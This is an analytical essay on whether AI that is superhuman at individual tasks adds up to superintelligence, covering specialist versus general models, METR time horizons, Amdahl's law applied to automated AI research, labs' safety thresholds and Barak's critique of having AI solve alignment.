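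Developers now sell single models that translate, write software and prove theorems. On this point, events since 2019 have favoured Ngo over Drexler, who found it hard to imagine what it could even mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge. *Astral Codex Ten*'s *Open Thread 208* quotes a later comment in which Ngo says he expects "unified non-modular AGIs", whereas Drexler's main focus is on modularity. Neither view has clearly won, though, because one broad model can still do a limited job within a larger system, and another copy of it can check the results.

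### Referrals and combinations

A system whose specialist parts are all superhuman can still do worse than humans if it sends tasks to the wrong parts. Suppose that human doctors refer 90 per cent of a hospital's patients to the right department, and that each department treats 90 per cent of those patients correctly. If patients sent to the wrong department never get the right treatment, the hospital succeeds with 81 per cent of patients. If machines that treat 95 per cent correctly then replace the departments, and a program that is right 80 per cent of the time replaces the referring doctors, the success rate falls to 76 per cent, although every department is now superhuman.

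One can reply that referring patients is a cognitive task too, so claim (a), read strictly, implies that there can also be a superhuman program for referrals. With that program, the machine hospital wins. The reply is correct, but it adds a task that people might not have considered when they agreed that every task on the list could be done at a superhuman level.

Some problems require several skills at once. A set of 100 skills contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 combinations of three and about 75 million combinations of five. Nobody could build a specialist for each combination, or even test whether the existing specialists can handle them all.

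The difficulty is smaller than these figures imply. Few people will ever need juggling, tax law and marine biology at the same time, and specialist systems can handle many useful combinations by working in turn. For example, one can translate a Hungarian patient's letter and another can then make the diagnosis. Still, if only one in a thousand of the combinations of five needed special treatment, that would be about 75,000 combinations.

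Having separate systems take turns fails when each skill depends on the other. A translator who knows no medicine may tidy up a vague phrase that a doctor would have asked about, and the diagnostic machine then gets no sign that the original was vague. Ngo's example is his own essay replying to Drexler. As he wrote, he had to keep in mind a changing overall impression of Drexler's ideas, so he couldn't see how one service could do the understanding while another did the writing.

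Ngo allows that a mind can have parts, but he thinks people aren't clever enough to say what the best parts would be or how they should communicate. He therefore expects a system that learns its own internal divisions to do better than one whose divisions people have to specify or understand. A defender of services could let a development service work out the divisions. But people might then be unable to follow what the parts were doing, so services would lose one of their attractions.

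### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

One trained system may combine skills better than a collection of separate systems, but it could still be worse at each skill. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that it will be worse, and that AI researchers should therefore build specialists. They base part of their case on the "no free lunch" theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997.

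A small example shows what the theorem proves. A dealer lays down three cards, each red or black, and you have to guess the third after seeing the first two. There are eight possible sequences. Always guessing that the third card will match the second is right for four of them, and so is always guessing the opposite. Every other rule also gets four right, because each of the four possible openings can be followed by red or black, and a guess is right for only one of the two. So if all eight sequences count equally, every rule scores 50 per cent.

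The same goes for learning and search methods in general. If all possible problems count equally, no method does better on average than any other on cases it hasn't yet examined.

Goldfeder and colleagues infer that a system can do well only by making assumptions that fit its problems, and that a specialist's assumptions can fit better than a generalist's. Only the first claim follows from the theorem. A specialist also scores no better than anyone else when averaged over all possible problems. It has an advantage only because only some of those problems occur in the world, and a generalist can take advantage of that too. For example, if the dealers at every table favour runs of one colour, a player who discovers this at the first table will win at all of them.

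Real tasks share a good deal in this way. Objects persist when nobody is looking at them, arithmetic is the same in physics and in bookkeeping, and most professional work involves reading. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that training one system on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. They add that it can also do harm, known as "negative transfer", when tasks compete for the network's capacity or training for one undoes training for another. How often each happens depends on the actual tasks and can't be worked out from the theorem.

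The other part of the case is that if a system spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each one approaches zero. However, people care about a finite number of tasks, and what a system learns for one may help with others. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, began with the same puzzle. If limited resources force every mind to specialise, general intelligence shouldn't exist, yet people and some animals seem to have it. His solution is that easy tasks take fewer resources. If two easy situations and one hard one all come up equally often, evolution is more likely to produce a species that can cope with the two easy ones than a species that can cope with the hard one. On this account, limited resources can favour breadth, but mostly for easy tasks. The resource argument for specialists is stronger for something as hard as predicting the shapes of proteins.

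Even if specialised systems outperformed general ones at every task, that would not refute claim (b). Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry would match a specialist at either, but they make an exception for a system that "internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending each query to a different part of its network. They also recommend joining specialists together where necessary. Having separate parts would not make such a system any less superhuman. And, as with Kevin Kelly's similar argument, a general system that does worse than a specialised machine may still do better than people.

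### General models against specialist models

Mathematicians and programmers can now write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and several groups have trained models specifically to write Lean proofs. Tests from 2026 let us compare these specialist models with general ones.

In February, the specialists still led on familiar mathematics. In *MathlibLemma* (2026), the specialist Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 27.4 per cent of statements from foundational areas, against 22.4 per cent for the reasoning version of GPT-5.1, but it did much worse on abstract mathematics. In March, *TaoBench* (2026) stated problems in two ways, using either the definitions in Lean's standard library, on which the specialists had trained, or different ones. General models lost to the specialists on the first version and roughly matched or beat them on the second. The paper attributes this to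 the general models' skill at using the examples in front of them rather than to greater skill at proving things, which seems to support the learning view.

By September the general models were well ahead of the specialists at single steps. *ProofGap* (2026) cut proofs into short gaps and gave each model eight attempts to fill each one. The weakest general model filled 65 per cent of the gaps, and the strongest specialist filled about 40 per cent. Size may explain part of the difference, since one of the specialists has only 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading general models are likely to have.

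A comparison in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) comes closer to holding size constant. Two models from the same family, each with about 7 billion parameters, attempted 30 competition problems using the same search method. The one trained for mathematics solved ten and the general one solved nine. A difference of one problem is too small to show which model is better, but a large advantage for specialists would probably have shown up.

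Special procedures don't seem to help much more than special training. *h1* (2026) put general models in a simple loop, in which the model keeps correcting its proof or trying another approach until it succeeds or reaches a spending cap. With a cap of under $9, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 66 problems from one set, as many as a rival proving agent. The simple loop often matched or beat more elaborate, specialised workflows that used the same model at a similar cost.

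These models are general only in a relative sense, because their developers have trained them on a great deal of mathematics. The results still count against the idea that a system must give up all other abilities to be good at proofs.

Specialisation can also make a system less useful as part of a larger one. In applied mathematics, a solver often has to construct an object before proving anything about it. *Construction-Verification* (2026) found that specialist provers frequently did not follow instructions to do this and tried to fit everything into one theorem, although they did at least as well as general models on standard proofs. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tested whether models could judge proofs, and specialist provers did worse than both general models and models trained as judges, probably because their developers had trained them to write correct proofs, not to recognise incorrect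 ones. A collection of such specialists would need other parts to interpret the instructions and check the work.

The evidence from protein design is more mixed. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. The figures below come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), and a Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

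| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Design a protein around a fixed part (computer test) | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Design a protein with a given overall fold (computer test) | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fit a small molecule to a protein (computer test) | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Design a small protein that binds to a target (laboratory test) | 10.9% | 19% (RFdiffusion) |

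The general models lead in every row except the one that involved a laboratory. The 43.7 per cent is from an internal research model, and GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion on that test. Computer tests may also be a poor guide to real usefulness, as OpenAI said of one of its own specialist protein models in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*.

The laboratory row is hard to interpret too. Of 322 designs, 35 bound to their targets, but 18 of those 35 were for just one of the five targets, so the rate depends heavily on the choice of targets. RFdiffusion's 19 per cent comes from a separate experiment. The general model also relied on specialist models to supply the amino-acid sequences and select which candidates to test. General models remain weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, which is AlphaFold's speciality and the example that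 Goldfeder and colleagues use.

So specialists keep an advantage at some hard scientific tasks and have lost it at others. This hardly matters for claim (b), because a general model can call on a specialist when a task requires one, as it did in the protein experiment. A general model also routes tasks better than Drexler's lookup table, since it can understand the problem before choosing a specialist.

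### From single tasks to whole projects

A system that beats people at every small task may still do worse than them at the larger job those tasks make up. A machine with a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through a hundred steps without an error. Goldfeder and colleagues use the same arithmetic to argue against today's language models, which produce text one piece at a time. If the chance of an error at each piece is *e*, the chance that *n* pieces are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer.

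The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them. The second assumption greatly affects the result. The figures below give the chance that a machine that gets 99 per cent of steps right finishes with no errors left.

| Mistakes that the machine catches and repairs | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 37% |
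| Ninety-nine in a hundred | 99% | 90% |

Without any repairs, the machine would need to get 99.9 per cent of steps right to have a 90 per cent chance of finishing a hundred of them. If it got only 99 per cent right, it would have the same chance by catching and repairing nine mistakes in ten. A list of scores for separate steps would show 99 per cent in every row and omit the repairs.

Mathematics suits machines unusually well because the proof checker Lean rejects a faulty proof at once, so a model that makes a mistake can try again. The simple loop in *h1* relies on this. Software is similar when programmers have good tests, which may be why a model could move half a million lines of code to another language. The managers of a clinic have no such check. If they sign a bad lease or hire the wrong nurse, they may not find out until a year later, and they can't go back and try a different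 choice.

Even in mathematics, systems can be much better at single steps than at whole exercises. On a single attempt, one specialist prover in *ProofGap* filled 29.7 per cent of gaps but completed only 4.0 per cent of the exercises that the gaps came from. It would complete about that share if each exercise took two or three independent steps of that difficulty. In another comparison, this kind of prover could fill at least one gap in 78 per cent of the exercises it couldn't complete in eight attempts, but at least three quarters of the gaps in only 5 per cent.

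*ProofGap* provides a more direct test. All its general models beat all the specialists at filling gaps. On complete exercises, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were still clearly ahead, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 did no better than the specialists. Being better at the steps therefore didn't guarantee being better at the whole, even on textbook-style exercises. This compares machines with machines, and the limit on proof length may have hurt models that write at length, but nothing in the result suggests that a comparison with people would turn out differently.

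Claim (c) adds that the opponent is a group. People in a team catch one another's mistakes, partly because they have different training and different blind spots. A developer can run a thousand copies of a model, but if they all overlook the same error, a thousand checks are worth no more than one. Different models would make better critics, which is an argument for Drexler's variety of services even if one general model could do all the work. The machines do have some advantages over a team, such as speed and the ability to share everything they know. (Their speed may help less than it seems to, if the project has to wait for a few slow tasks.)

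### What is on the list?

Whether claim (c) follows from being superhuman at every task depends on what counts as a task. If the list of tasks includes "run a clinic for a year", then a system that is superhuman at every task on it runs clinics better than people do, and no further step is necessary. But anyone who doubted that a machine could run a clinic better than a good team will then doubt the premise that it is superhuman at every task. The argument from evolution doesn't address this doubt, since it is about single brains and not organisations.

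If the list instead contains only small tasks, such as reading a scan or answering a letter, it is much easier to believe that AI can be superhuman at each one, and for some tasks it already is. But it no longer follows that the result is one superintelligent system. Someone or something still has to decide which letters to answer first, notice when the scans and the letters contradict each other, and remember in November why the clinic changed its rules in March.

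The obvious compromise is to list the small tasks and add the work that connects them, such as referring, planning, checking and setting priorities. This solves most of the problem, and it is probably what people have in mind when they move quickly from superhuman tasks to superintelligence. But it also makes the premise stronger than it sounds. Running a clinic consists mostly of planning its year and correcting the plan as things go wrong, so assuming that a machine does this better than any human team comes close to assuming that it runs the clinic better. There is also no way to tell from the list whether it is complete. If a project needs a connecting skill that nobody listed, the machine could do every listed task perfectly and still fail.

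Researchers can at least measure how much the gap matters by testing the same systems on tasks of increasing size, as ProofGap does with gaps and exercises. If a machine's lead over people shrinks as the jobs grow from an hour to a day to a month, its scores on small tasks are a poor guide to how well it would run a clinic. If the lead stays the same, it is reasonable to expect it to hold for somewhat longer jobs too, though a month is still much shorter than the ten years that Genewein and colleagues give their experts.

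## How AI research and jobs are divided into tasks to measure automation

AI laboratories and forecasters test systems on tasks of different sizes to learn how much human work AI can take over. They split a kind of work into tasks, find out which ones AI systems can do, and infer how much faster the work as a whole will go. AI research gets the most attention because AI systems that can do it could speed up the development of their successors, as I. J. Good predicted.

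### OpenAI's count of its own research tasks

Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running the training, analysing the results and communicating them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used this list to sort the output of the company's coding agents and see what its researchers use AI for. These agents are AI systems that work through a job by themselves, using tools such as a command line. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output.

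Such a count shows where people use AI, but not how much it helps. For example, a decision to drop a project takes one sentence and may save a month of work.

OpenAI's November 2026 study *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* covers the tasks that researchers hand to agents. OpenAI estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models for users.

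The 46 per cent figure covers only work that researchers chose to hand over, so it doesn't measure the share of AI research that agents can do. The rate will rise as researchers learn what agents are good at and give them more of it, and fall as researchers become more ambitious. It also depends on the mix of work. At the rates above, a team that hands over four monitoring jobs for every job writing serving code would see 68 per cent succeed, while a team using the same agents with the opposite mix would see 36 per cent.

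The way OpenAI judges success may also favour tasks with clear results, which are probably easier for agents than tasks whose results people argue about. In the September study, an AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain.

A task could count as successful even if a human had helped. Over the six months before the September study, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI still says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", but its definition allows for plenty of help. It defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by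 March 2028.

Researchers evidently find the agents useful at these success rates. In August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent time a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. A failed attempt wastes little of a researcher's time if the failure is easy to spot.

### METR's time horizons

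METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

To measure it, METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, six times each. METR fits a curve that gives an agent's chance of success for each human time, and reads off the time at which the chance is 50 per cent. In its simplest form, the curve could be

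chance of success = 1 / (1 + t/h)

where t is the human time and h is the horizon. A model with a horizon of eight hours would then succeed at 89 per cent of one-hour tasks, 80 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon would be two hours. Real curves can be steeper or flatter than this.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not agents, which usually finish several times faster when they succeed. A long horizon doesn't make a model superhuman. The model could match METR's professionals on every task and still be worse than the best human at each one, because those professionals have about five years' experience on average and come to each task without background knowledge, as a new employee would.

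METR also has a rule for what counts as one task, which the bundle view lacked. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. In a long task, the later steps depend on the earlier ones, as in debugging a system where each repair exposes a new fault. The rule is good for software but harder to apply to running a clinic, which combines letters that are easy to divide among people with planning that isn't.

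A single time horizon doesn't show how much a model's performance varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons have grown faster than expected. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, according to her post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few tasks long enough that the best models would fail at them, and it later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

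METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, this length would grow tenfold in a year and reach a working year in about twenty months. Testing this properly would be difficult, because a person would have to spend a year on each task to measure how long it takes.

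The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's earlier analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But systematic errors in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon might be 5 hours or 28. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, the doubling time could also be wrong.

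The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of human time. Getting from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than getting from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart needn't mean that ability is growing at a steady rate.

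### Work without an answer key

A computer can score nearly all of METR's original tasks, which come mainly from software, machine learning and security. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic checks score it. It expects time horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or more.

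The November update therefore included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He compares the forecasts with data on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. For the best models at the start of September, the forecasts imply an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam's estimate for real work at OpenAI is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter.

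The gap is real, but this comparison probably overstates it. Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from Epoch AI's general index, and METR didn't measure it directly. Real requests can also be impossible or badly described, as Naam discusses. If 15 per cent of requests can't be done as asked, an agent has to succeed at 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. If a quarter can't be done, no agent can reach 80 per cent. At 50 per cent success the two kinds of evidence are closer. OpenAI's agents manage nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, while METR's chart has reached a working week, which is ten to twenty times longer. That is still a big difference, and it suggests that agents do better on automatically marked tasks than on research as a whole.

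### The tasks left over

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days' worth of the work 100 times faster. That part now takes 0.9 days. The other 10 days are unchanged, so the project takes 10.9 days and goes about 9 times faster, not 90 or 100. The general formula, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, is

speed-up = 1 / (share left over + share automated ÷ speed gain)

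| Share of the work that becomes 100 times faster | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

In the 90 per cent case, the tenth of the work that people still do takes up 92 per cent of the shortened project. Making the AI ten times faster still would raise the speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9, while automating half of the leftover work would raise it to nearly 17. Forecasters should therefore focus more on what agents can't do than on how fast they do the rest. OpenAI expects that in its own research, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's time and limit progress, and that a shortage of computing power may limit it too.

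The formula uses shares of time, not numbers of tasks, and it assumes that a project always needs the same amount of each kind of work. In practice, the amounts can change. If experiments come to take almost no effort, researchers can run a hundred of them instead of spending a week choosing the best one, and the project goes faster than the formula predicts. It goes slower than predicted if the AI's output creates new work, such as checking.

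METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best available evidence on a whole research programme. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check these conclusions very well because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

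Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, infers that the strongest bottleneck views must be wrong, since research has doubled in speed without running short of computing power for experiments, though he adds that a shortage could still come later. The formula allows for the acceleration to end soon or to continue much further. If AI alone had doubled the speed of research, the leftover share could be at most half. A leftover share of 40 per cent would limit research to 2.5 times its original speed, so the acceleration would be nearly over, while a share of 2 per cent would raise the limit to 50 times.

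### Is a job the sum of its tasks?

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some when machines without human help could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations.

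The 69-year gap between the researchers' forecasts for tasks and occupations makes no sense if a job is just the sum of its tasks, because a machine that can do every task can do every job. Reluctance to employ machines shouldn't explain the gap, since both questions were about feasibility. Perhaps the researchers believed that a job involves more than its tasks. Or perhaps "task" made them think of translating a page, and "occupation" of a nurse or a judge. Either way, people don't seem to treat a job as the sum of its tasks, though this doesn't show that they are right.

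The forecasts in a similar survey the year before were 2060 and 2164, so both dates moved earlier, but a large gap remained between them. Both surveys predate reasoning models, and their dates are now of little use.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a set of tasks that employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather the context and use the tools themselves, and examiners marked their work by the standards they expect of humans. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65 per cent of the marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index, met the standard for an employee.

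A score of 65 per cent doesn't mean that a model can do two-thirds of the job, because fixing a report that lacks a third of what it should contain may take an editor an hour or may mean starting again. Epoch AI's staff may also have been strict because they were judging their own possible replacements, but they know best what the work requires.

### A good average that is hard to use

An AI system can be right most of the time and still save little work if its users can't tell when it is wrong. The economist Joshua Gans analyses this problem in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. He places tasks along a line so that similar tasks are next to each other. The AI has the right answer at scattered points, and it estimates the answers between them by drawing a straight line from each point to the next. Its estimates are good near those points and worst in the middle of a long gap.

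Gans compares this to a bridge whose planks sag more over longer spans. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but 80 per cent of the walk across is on the long ones, so the walker's average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who won't risk an average above 6 metres would accept the bridge based on the ordinary average and refuse it based on the walker's. If the supports are placed at random, the walker's average is twice the ordinary one. Adding supports to shorten the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres improves the whole bridge, but 80 per cent of the walk is still on the longer spans. Gans thinks this helps explain why models keep making surprising mistakes even as they improve on benchmarks.

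The difference between 5 and 6.8 arises only if examiners average over gaps. A benchmark made of randomly chosen requests from real users would give the higher figure directly. But even with a correct average, users don't know which answers are wrong, and that can take up a lot of their time. Suppose a task takes an hour to do and 20 minutes to check, and an AI gets it right 90 per cent of the time. A user who knows in advance which tasks the AI will get wrong can do those by hand, and spends an average of 6 minutes per task, which is ten times as fast as working without the AI. A user who doesn't know has to check everything and redo the failures, which takes an average of 26 minutes per task and is only 2.3 times as fast.

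In Gans's model, a system that shows how uncertain it is can be worth using even where trusting it blindly would be a mistake. Users can also learn from experience where a system is reliable, but they learn slowly if their tasks vary a lot. OpenAI's success rates for different kinds of research roughly show where its systems are reliable. A researcher who has seen them can delegate the monitoring and check the serving code closely.

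### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

When assessing danger, one ability can matter more than the average. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would be dangerous even if it did badly at most other tasks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has separate thresholds for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity and for AI self-improvement. A model that reaches any of them needs extra safeguards, whatever its other scores. Safety rules therefore have to depend on a model's most dangerous ability, unlike Fourati's measure of AGI, which gives most influence to the weakest abilities.

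In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, and it restricted work on the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. This slowed research on Astra, but the total amount of training barely fell because other models took up about 85 per cent of the computing power Astra lost.

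Separate thresholds work best if the abilities are independent. Models' scores tend to rise together, so a model that reaches one threshold is probably closer to the others too. Skill at programming, for example, helps with both hacking and AI research. A danger that requires several abilities could also arise while each is still below its threshold.

Anthropic defines its threshold for AI research by the rate of progress rather than by a list of tasks. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a model reaches the threshold when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when the automation of research is a plausible cause. This avoids the problem of tasks that remain unautomated, because any that matter slow the overall rate. But it is hard to tell when a model has reached the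 threshold. Anthropic said in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that it already has. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times includes values both below and above the required doubling.

### The plan to build an AI safety researcher

Some people hope to use AI's uneven abilities to make it safe. They would build an AI that is expert or superhuman at AI research, have it solve alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), and only then deploy AGI. AI research is only part of what people do, so a system built for it should be easier to make safe than AGI. The plan fits the bundle view because it assumes developers can make machines superhuman at this work well before machines are powerful at everything else. OpenAI similarly hopes that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher,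 though it admits it doesn't yet know how to get all the way there safely.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, published on Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak objects to the plan of having an expert AI researcher solve AI safety. The plan needs time between the arrival of that researcher and the wide use of powerful AI agents, and he expects no such gap. Many companies are releasing systems whose abilities improve unevenly and continuously, so by the time a superhuman safety researcher exists, AI will already be at work throughout society, including in dangerous roles. He also doubts that one brilliant idea will solve the problem, because safety, like computer security, needs many layers of protection, which people are slow to adopt. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for verifying data, had weaknesses, yet many systems still used it in 2020. Finally, alignment may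 not be a narrow problem, because governing an intelligence is only partly a technical matter. Even the AI researcher would need to browse the web and install other people's software, which would give attackers a way in.

The first objection has held up well. Companies already use AI agents on a huge scale, and OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is still more than a year away. The second is harder to judge because AI systems have recently produced some brilliant ideas in mathematics. But a proof checker could confirm those ideas, and alignment has no comparable tool.

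Designing good tests for AI systems is a large part of safety research, but in METR's test of judgement, the models produced no tests that METR's staff wanted to use. If agents stay better at writing code than at deciding what is worth testing, they will speed up building powerful models more than making them safe. Barak would instead have developers spend a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing power on safety at every stage, whichever skill arrives first, without waiting for AI to take over the problem.
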